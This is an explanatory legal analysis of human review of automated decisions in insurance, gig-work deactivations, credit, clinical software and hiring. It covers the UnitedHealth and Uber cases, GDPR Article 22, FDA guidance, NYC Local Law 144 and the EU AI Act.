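Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Each member receives an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the plan's terms. According to the complaint, it states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. Tunheim reasoned that comparing this statement with UnitedHealth's conduct would not require him to rule on anyone's medical needs. He refused the company's request to reconsider, but confirmed in June 2025 that the claims cover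 only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

UnitedHealth therefore faces this lawsuit largely because of a sentence in its own document. If it had written only that the plan would decide whether care was necessary, the contract claims would probably have failed with the rest. Part of the Cigna case also depends on the plan's wording. Because the plan referred to a medical director, the plaintiffs could allege that Cigna's use of software was a breach of duty.

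The sentence is fairly broad, which may help UnitedHealth. It mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, and the coordinators are clinicians. If the evidence shows that coordinators and doctors used nH Predict as one of several sources of information, the company could well have kept its word. The plaintiffs need to show that the software replaced the coordinators and doctors.

The promise also affects how the plaintiffs measure their loss. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members paid for a clinician's judgement but got a decision made by a computer, so their insurance was worth less than its price. On that theory, a member could have lost money even if the denial was medically correct. The plaintiffs also propose a more conventional measure based on the harm from the breach itself.

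UnitedHealth has answered with the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company raised this defence more than a year after the deadline for amending its answer. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed it anyway, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). If the doctrine applies, it could defeat the overpayment theory, but not necessarily the breach-of-contract claim.

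### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

The parties fought hardest over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to limit it to whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors, and it objected to requests about design, staff incentives and oversight. In March 2026 Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) draws the following lines:

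| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Documents on types of facility where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
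| Money | Savings on post-hospital care that it expected from buying naviHealth | The group's overall value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI for post-hospital claims | Internal inquiries into its other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-hospital care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
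| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and the names of its members | |
| Individual decisions | Contact details of staff who decided to end coverage for 300 patients | The same details for every patient in the proposed class |

Elkins also ordered the company to produce all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict. She refused a broader request for material on whether it met accepted standards of medical practice.

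Withholding the source code makes sense for a contract claim, which depends on who made the decisions, not how well the software predicts. But without the code, the plaintiffs can't rerun the software on past patients, so any evidence of nH Predict's accuracy that emerges from the case will probably come from UnitedHealth's own analyses.

The records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using naviHealth, may matter more than the code. If the case files show that coverage usually ended close to the predicted day, the plaintiffs would say that staff followed the software's predictions. UnitedHealth could reply that an accurate tool will match what clinicians decide independently. Comparing when coverage ended before and after the change would help to separate these explanations. So would the coordinators' evaluations, if they show that the company rewarded or punished people for how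 closely they followed the predictions.

The order also matters to other companies with committees that oversee AI, because those committees' records could become evidence in lawsuits. UnitedHealth argued that its AI Review Board was irrelevant to a contract dispute. Elkins disagreed, finding the board's review of nH Predict directly relevant to the company's alleged conduct. The board's minutes could strongly support UnitedHealth if they show that it tested how often clinicians departed from the predictions and acted on the results, but could badly damage its defense if they show that managers ignored members' warnings that coordinators felt unable to disagree.

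It is safer for a company to keep its records and act on what they show than to keep fewer. Without them, it would have to defend thousands of old decisions from its employees' memories, and it could not do what Cigna did with its letters.

Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, an article for the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, link the court's approach to the insurer's contractual promises. Their reading suggests that another company could reduce its legal risk by promising less. It could delete the sentence about physicians, or state that software helps to schedule and prepare reviews. An accurate description would also be better for customers. But deleting the promise would do little to protect an insurer where the law requires a clinician anyway.

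UnitedHealth had to start producing this material in the spring. Hilton reports that the company received an extension to 29 April because some of the records were almost nine years old. The public may see little of the material because the parties have already asked the court to keep some filings sealed. Georgetown Law's list of the case's major filings ran to 18 September 2026 and included no judgment on the merits. The judge had not yet approved a class either.

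### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Before the current debate about AI, California already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, made that rule more specific and has applied since January 2025. An insurer that uses AI to review care must ensure that the tool considers the patient's own medical history and circumstances and does not rely solely on group data. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision, considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's records.

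PxDx would raise the same question under SB 1120 that Drozd considered under the older rule, which is whether a doctor who signs a batch has decided anything. The act does not set a minimum review time. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, addresses the problem more directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on another source's recommendation. This seems to rule out batch approval, although an insurer could still argue about how much an individual review involves.

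State laws like these do not cover every patient. ERISA overrides many state rules on employee health plans but exempts laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's older clinician rule qualifies for this exemption because it changes the terms that insurers and customers can agree to. A Californian can no longer accept decisions by software in return for a lower premium. The exemption does not apply when employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims, so the rule may not cover many people with a Cigna card. Medicare Advantage plans are also mostly exempt from the rule because federal law governs them.

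Under a federal requirement specific to those plans, a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. For coverage from 2024 onwards, plans must also base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, clinical notes and doctors' recommendations.

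The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth failed to do almost exactly what the guidance describes. The agency proposed a further provision on AI for 2026 but left it out of the final rule, so plans' use of AI is still governed mainly by the general requirements.

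Patients have difficulty enforcing these rules. The agency can penalise a plan that breaks them, and a patient can appeal a denial. But under Tunheim's ruling, members can't use state law to sue UnitedHealth for violating the Medicare rules, even though those rules require more of a reviewer than the company's own document does. They can sue because UnitedHealth told them in that document that clinicians would decide.

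## Uber's driver deactivations: when European law treats human review as symbolic

The American insurers face lawsuits largely because their documents promised that clinicians would decide. People in the European Union have a more general right to a human decision, whatever the company has promised. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account that someone needs for work can easily qualify.

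EU regulators read this right as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explained in a 2022 review for Jotwell. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A company relying on an exception must still provide safeguards, such as letting the person ask for a human to intervene.

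If a person took a meaningful part in the decision, the company needs no exception and does not have to provide these safeguards. In the Netherlands it may not have to explain its software either, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's regulator reads the right more broadly.

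The rest of the GDPR applies even when people make the decisions. In 2021, Spain's regulator accepted that employees of CaixaBank, not software, made the bank's individual pricing and credit decisions. It still fined the bank €6 million for profiling customers without informing them properly or obtaining valid consent, according to a survey of European cases by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2022).

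### How Uber said it reviewed suspected fraud

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for driver fraud. When it found a suspicious pattern, it sent a signal to a risk team in Kraków, and Uber could block the driver's account in the meantime. Under Uber's protocols, staff had to consider facts beyond the signal, and two of them had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account.

On paper, Uber's review was a much stronger checkpoint than a Cigna doctor signing a batch of denials. Two reviewers had to agree, and they were told to look beyond the software's output.

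Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts, with support from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber had accused each of them of fraud and told them its decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, notes that three of Uber's four messages to the drivers gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

The Amsterdam District Court sided with Uber in March 2021. It accepted that people had made the decisions but did not test whether staff followed the protocols. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The court therefore also refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. It considered the temporary blocks too minor to fall under Article 22, because they lasted only until the driver contacted Uber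 and had no long-term effect.

### What the appeal court found missing

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and so treated the closures as solely automated decisions.

The court's objections were mostly about evidence. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków staff had, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber also had not explained how the staff influenced the outcome, and it had not contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation.

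The judges ruled against Uber because it failed to prove that its staff had read the software's signals before approving them. They did not find that the staff had approved the signals unread. A written protocol proves little about what reviewers do, but a decision log could have shown how many signals the team dismissed and how long it spent on each case.

The fourth driver, whom reports of the case call plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the driver's account, and nobody disputed this claim. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

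An interview is better evidence than a protocol, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer could have changed the result. A review can also be careful without an interview, since the radiologists in the Swedish trial never spoke to the women whose mammograms they read. But when a driver is accused of fraud, the driver may be the only person who knows that a closed road caused a strange detour. The software's data probably wouldn't show the closure, so reviewers who never asked the driver would have had little chance of catching the error.

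The interview also weakened the fourth driver's claim to an explanation. Because a person had taken part, the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request for information about automated decisions. That driver had at least received a message describing the alleged conduct.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It also said the ruling concerned a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

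### What Uber had to disclose

The court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers, at an aggregate level, which factors were behind the decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber does not have to disclose its source code to meet this standard, but a general statement that software looks for fraud is not enough.

Uber argued that the information was a trade secret and would help fraudsters avoid detection. That concern is reasonable for some details, such as the exact number of cancelled trips that triggers a signal. But the court held that Uber's refusal to give the drivers any of the information was neither necessary nor proportionate. As Metikoš notes, Uber could have protected its secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

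In linked rulings on the same day, the court applied similar reasoning to decisions that no person reviewed. Uber had to explain how it used automated decisions to set pay and allocate rides, because successive small fare decisions together determine a driver's income. Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had to disclose information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work.

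Uber then failed to comply for two of the drivers. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software. It had again argued that the decisions were not automated. The judge refused to cap the penalties and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

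The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the right to an explanation. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it required companies to give people enough contextual information to check whether the decision was accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) quotes the court's demand for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. A reviewer's signature does not provide that link, so a company that wants explainable decisions needs more than a review checkpoint.

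### When human involvement counts as meaningful

The Amsterdam judgment fits guidance that European data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, which requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who routinely applies the software's output does not meet this standard.

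The Future of Privacy Forum's survey includes cases in which regulators and courts accepted human review and others in which they rejected it.

| Case | What people did | Was it human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Grindr, a dating app (Spain) | Staff analysed the software's signals before removing content or blocking accounts | Yes |
| CaixaBank (Spain) | Employees used their own judgement on prices and credit | Yes |
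| Job centre (Austria) | Trained counsellors weighed factors that the algorithm ignored, such as motivation and debt | Yes |
| Gun licences (Netherlands) | A police chief considered an automated questionnaire, a background check and the applicant's statements | Yes |
| Foodinho, a delivery company (Italy) | Employees set the parameters of the system that assigned deliveries | No |
| Exam monitoring at a university (Portugal) | Professors would have decided whether to act on fraud scores, without guidelines on interpreting them | No |

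The Austrian job centre had one of the better review designs. It trained its counsellors to treat the algorithm's result as one source among several, and its guidelines named specific reasons to depart from that result. In the Portuguese case, the professors' professional standing did not by itself ensure meaningful review. They had full authority to ignore the fraud scores, but the regulator thought that without criteria they would tend to confirm them.

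The Dutch gun-licence case is less convincing. A bad questionnaire result did not automatically lead to refusal, but the police chief refused the licence unless something clearly cast doubt on that result, so the software set the default decision.

Grindr and CaixaBank are the clearest cases in which regulators accepted a company's human review, but neither is a very safe model. Spain's regulator seems to have relied mainly on what the employees were supposed to do, as the first Dutch court did with Uber. Nothing in the survey suggests that anyone measured how many of the software's errors the employees caught. The survey predates Uber's defeat on appeal. That judgment does not bind Spanish authorities, but it gives claimants a reason to ask for evidence.

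Meta argued about its product reviews that AI makes no risk decisions if it only applies rules that people wrote. In the Foodinho decision, Italy's regulator rejected that reasoning for decisions about individuals, because the people who set the parameters had never considered the particular courier. Article 22 doesn't apply in the same way to Meta's reviews, which concern products.

### Decisions that software makes before the reviewer arrives

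In every case the Future of Privacy Forum studied, the court or regulator looked at the last stage of the process to judge whether the process was automated. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that focusing on the last stage can distract from more important earlier steps.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software selects 20, and a manager spends an hour on each before choosing one. The manager's choice is a human decision, but software alone rejected the other 980 people. The software may also have affected the 20 finalists, if it ranked them or removed stronger candidates the manager would have compared them with.

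Binns and Veale identify five complications of this kind. Human input may be adequate overall but absent for some groups of people. It may be unclear which step is "the decision". The law does not specify whether an effect must occur or only be possible. Earlier automated steps can rule out results before a person sees the case. A focus on the final step can hide how much the earlier steps mattered. They doubt that courts or regulators will find clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

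The EU's Court of Justice partly answered them in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA refused to disclose what information it had used and how it was weighted, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

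The court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore moved the legal duty to SCHUFA, which had the information.

SCHUFA also created another way for human review to fail. The question in the Uber case was whether the reviewers had done more than a symbolic check. Under SCHUFA, a credit score can count as an automated decision even when a loan officer carefully reviews every application, if the officer relies heavily on the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that a company can meet the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

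The court did not say how strong the software's influence has to be. A low override rate would be an obvious sign of influence but, as with the radiologists, could also mean that the software was usually right. A company that improves its software could therefore find it harder to show that its staff do not rely on the score, unless they also assess some cases without seeing it.

SCHUFA also leaves some of Binns and Veale's complications unsettled. It deals most directly with a score that one company produces and another uses to decide on a contract. An employer's software that only reorders applications may greatly influence the outcome without producing anything a court would recognise as a decision.

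### The €825 million fine

For years, many scholars, including contributors to EU Law Analysis, expected the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to have no practical effect. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking those rules and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, described it as the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

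The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

The authority objected to temporary blocks for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority's objections did not cover permanent closures for fraud, which Uber's risk team reviewed and the Amsterdam judges considered in 2023. The authority may have given some weight to the team's reviews, or it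 may have concentrated on decisions that were easier to prove automated.

The finding on temporary blocks is probably more important for other companies, because in 2021 the District Court had dismissed such blocks as too minor. The regulator considered them significant because a blocked driver cannot earn money through Uber. A company that freezes an account immediately and has an expert review the case a few days later may therefore have made two decisions, and the expert reviewed only the second. The company could have the expert review the case before the freeze, or rely on one of Article 22's exceptions and provide the required safeguards. Reviewing first would be slow if the company needed to stop a fraud in progress.

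Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the temporary fraud suspensions, which may have affected many more people. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026.

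Uber faces another Dutch case over Article 22. A foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the earlier cases, has filed a collective claim that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are unlawful. Court papers on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, show that the foundation objects to the lack of any human intervention. Expert review would be hard to add because Uber sets a price and chooses a driver for every trip.

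In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would give companies less reason to involve a person, though the safeguards for the people affected would still matter.

### Britain moves review to after the decision

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These articles let companies fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, including most consumer credit decisions. The main restriction is on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

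If software closed a British driver's account today, the driver could no longer object merely because no person had reviewed the closure first, unless it involved sensitive data. The driver could still demand that someone review it afterwards, because a company that automates a decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Human review before a decision can catch errors in every case the company sends to a reviewer, but review after a complaint reaches only the people who complain. If 1,000 drivers wrongly lose their accounts and 50 contest it, even a perfect reviewer leaves 950 errors in place. Drivers who depend on the income have a strong reason to complain, so they might do so much more often than rejected job applicants, who may not know that software turned them down.

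The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can specify what that means. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave its interpretation in draft guidance in March 2026. As Leiu (2026) summarises it in *Automated decision-making*, someone with suitable training and the relevant data must review the decision while it can still be changed, and have the power to change it. As in the Foodinho case, designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

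The ICO published the guidance as a draft, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Many companies may not know whether their decisions legally count as solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those that automate recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to a report quoted by the legal publisher Chambers. An employer owes the new safeguards to applicants whom its software rejected before any manager saw them, even if it believes that its managers make the hiring decisions because they interview every finalist.

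## Rules a company can avoid by keeping a human in the decision

Uber argued that its reviewers kept permanent account closures outside Article 22, but it lost for lack of evidence. Several other laws stop applying, or apply less strictly, if a person keeps enough control of a decision. In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and some hiring software is exempt from New York City's bias audit. Such an exemption protects a company better than a defence in court, because it removes the duty the company could be accused of breaking. The effect on the people subject to these decisions depends on what the law requires of the reviewer.

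### Four conditions for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and many developers need its permission before they can sell one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's latest guidance, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

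1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of measurements from a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

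The first condition concerns the data the software analyses, regardless of who reviews its output. Transpara, the system in the Swedish breast-screening trial, analyses X-rays, so in the United States a radiologist's review could not exempt software like it. A single blood-glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, which the condition allows, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, which it does not.

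The third condition requires a health professional in the loop, so software that advises patients or their families doesn't qualify. But the FDA reads "health professional" broadly, to include nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as physicians.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers tell the professional what the software is for, what data it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. The guidance describes a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The program still fails the condition because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the record, whether the test data resemble the doctor's own patients,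 or which factors mattered most. A program that ranks cancer drugs can pass if it identifies the clinical studies closest to the patient's case and explains the ranking.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition even if its recommendations are well explained, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check them. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act quickly.

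### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device because it gave the professional no list of options. Under the new version, a "specific" output or directive still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new interpretation substantive but "a bit confusing".

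Law firms disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA's review, while Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Both conclusions can be right. The four conditions are the same as before, but the new policy lets some developers sell their products based only on FDA's stated intention not to enforce, which the agency could withdraw.

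The guidance illustrates the policy by pairing software that FDA would leave alone with a close relative that it would regulate.

| FDA would not enforce the device rules | FDA would regulate the software | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours | Urgency |
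| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Type of data |

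A professional could make the final decision in all eight cases. The distinction by urgency fits the reason for the exemption, because a doctor with only a minute to decide can't check a recommendation. The distinction by type of data fits it less well, since a radiologist can check the software's output against the image.

Allowing single recommendations also removes a modest safeguard against rubber-stamping. A doctor has to choose from a list of four antibiotics, but can accept a single suggestion without thinking about the alternatives.

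### Sepsis Watch and the meaning of "intended"

Duke University designed its Sepsis Watch system to qualify for the exemption. The system alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2020 paper quoted by Crootof and colleagues, its developers said they "worked closely with regulatory officials" so that it would qualify as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device.

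A developer with the same plan would have difficulty today. FDA's guidance classes software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm as a regulated device, because the output is specific and the decision is urgent. The guidance is not binding and does not mention Sepsis Watch, so it does not settle the status of Duke's system. But under the guidance, a hospital can't obtain the exemption for a sepsis alarm merely by leaving the treatment decision to a doctor.

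For less urgent software, the exemption depends on how the developer designs and describes the product. Crootof and colleagues point out that the legal test is whether the designer intended a professional to be in the loop, not whether one actually is. A program that displays its sources perfectly would still qualify even if a hospital's doctors accepted every recommendation without reviewing it. FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't ask them to measure what share of wrong recommendations users catch.

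The exemption also applies only to the product. The developer does not have to meet FDA's requirements, but the hospital and the doctor still owe the patient the same duties.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year for race and gender bias. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

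The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret that phrase to cover an employer that does any of the following:

- relies solely on the software's score, ranking or other simplified output
- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

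An employer that gives the software's score 30% of the weight, a work sample 30% and an interview 40% needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules the interviewer. If the employer changes the weights to 45%, 30% and 25%, it needs one, although the software and its biases are the same. Few employers use fixed percentages in hiring, so whether a company needs an audit often depends on how it chooses to describe its managers' thinking.

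The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final choice, so it avoids one weakness of the European rule on automated decisions.

### Why 373 missing audits do not prove 373 violations

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They found audits for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the numbers were 14 and 12.

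Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or completed one and decided not to publish it. It might also have decided that its managers keep enough discretion to put the software outside the law's definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

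Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. Some may have had no such software, so the replies don't show how many relied on human discretion. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. In several notices that the students found, companies said they did not rely *solely* on software, which is not enough to escape the law.

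Employers have a good reason to stay outside the scope of Local Law 144. The law does not ban biased software, but a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

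The study was limited to employers that hire Cornell graduates and was done only a few months after the law took effect. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice employers emailed to applicants afterwards.

A later audit of the city's enforcement suggests that the regulator didn't know much more than the students. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

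The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The most useful one for this exemption is that staff should, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software. An inspector can't tell from a published document whether a manager gives the job interview more weight than the score, but could compare applicants' scores with who was hired. If an employer's managers nearly always chose the highest-scoring applicant, that would be a reason to question its claim that the interview counted for more.

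### California defines the reviewer's job

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also exempt decisions with enough human involvement, which they define by what the reviewer does. From January 2027, businesses must comply when they use this technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. They must notify people, give them access to information about the decision, and in many cases let them opt out.

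A business avoids these duties if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

California's test is better than New York City's because it covers the work of reviewing a case. An interviewer who counts for 40% of the decision but doesn't understand the score would satisfy the city's rules but fail California's. A reviewer who signed batches of rejections without opening the files would also fail California's test. However, the business still judges whether its own reviewers qualify, and the rules don't specify how long reviewers must spend on a case or how many errors they must catch.

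### Europe's AI Act: a narrow exemption and a duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, though not for settling home-insurance claims like the one about water damage. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

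- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a report
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files

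The third job reverses the usual checkpoint. A person decides first, and the software looks for anomalies that a person then examines.

Companies can't use Article 6(3) to exempt most software that judges people. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or finances. Software that scores job applicants does this, so the New York employer's system would still be high-risk in Europe if the employer cut the score's weight from 45% to 30%, or even to 5%. A supplier that considers its system exempt must document its reasons before selling the system.

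The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providing it does not exempt a company from any rules. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

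Article 26 fills a gap in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Crootof and colleagues criticised that draft for mentioning overseers' competence, training and authority only in its non-binding preamble. They also objected that it required designers to keep people aware of automation bias without explaining how. The final text doesn't solve that second problem, and awareness may not be enough anyway, since professionals in the hiring and lending experiment were no less likely to follow software that they knew used gender and nationality.

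The EU AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't set a minimum review time or the share of errors reviewers must catch. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, fairly complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should meet the requirement. The paper's complaint that nobody has explained how it will be enforced goes too far, because national authorities will be able to fine a deployer that breaks Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

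The EU has also postponed the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers to 2 August 2028. Until the hiring duties apply, data-protection law remains a European job applicant's main protection against decisions made by software without human review.

### Colorado drops the duty to prevent discrimination

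Colorado's broad 2024 AI law will never take effect. After two years of delays and a federal lawsuit, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the replacement drops impact assessments, risk-assessment programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

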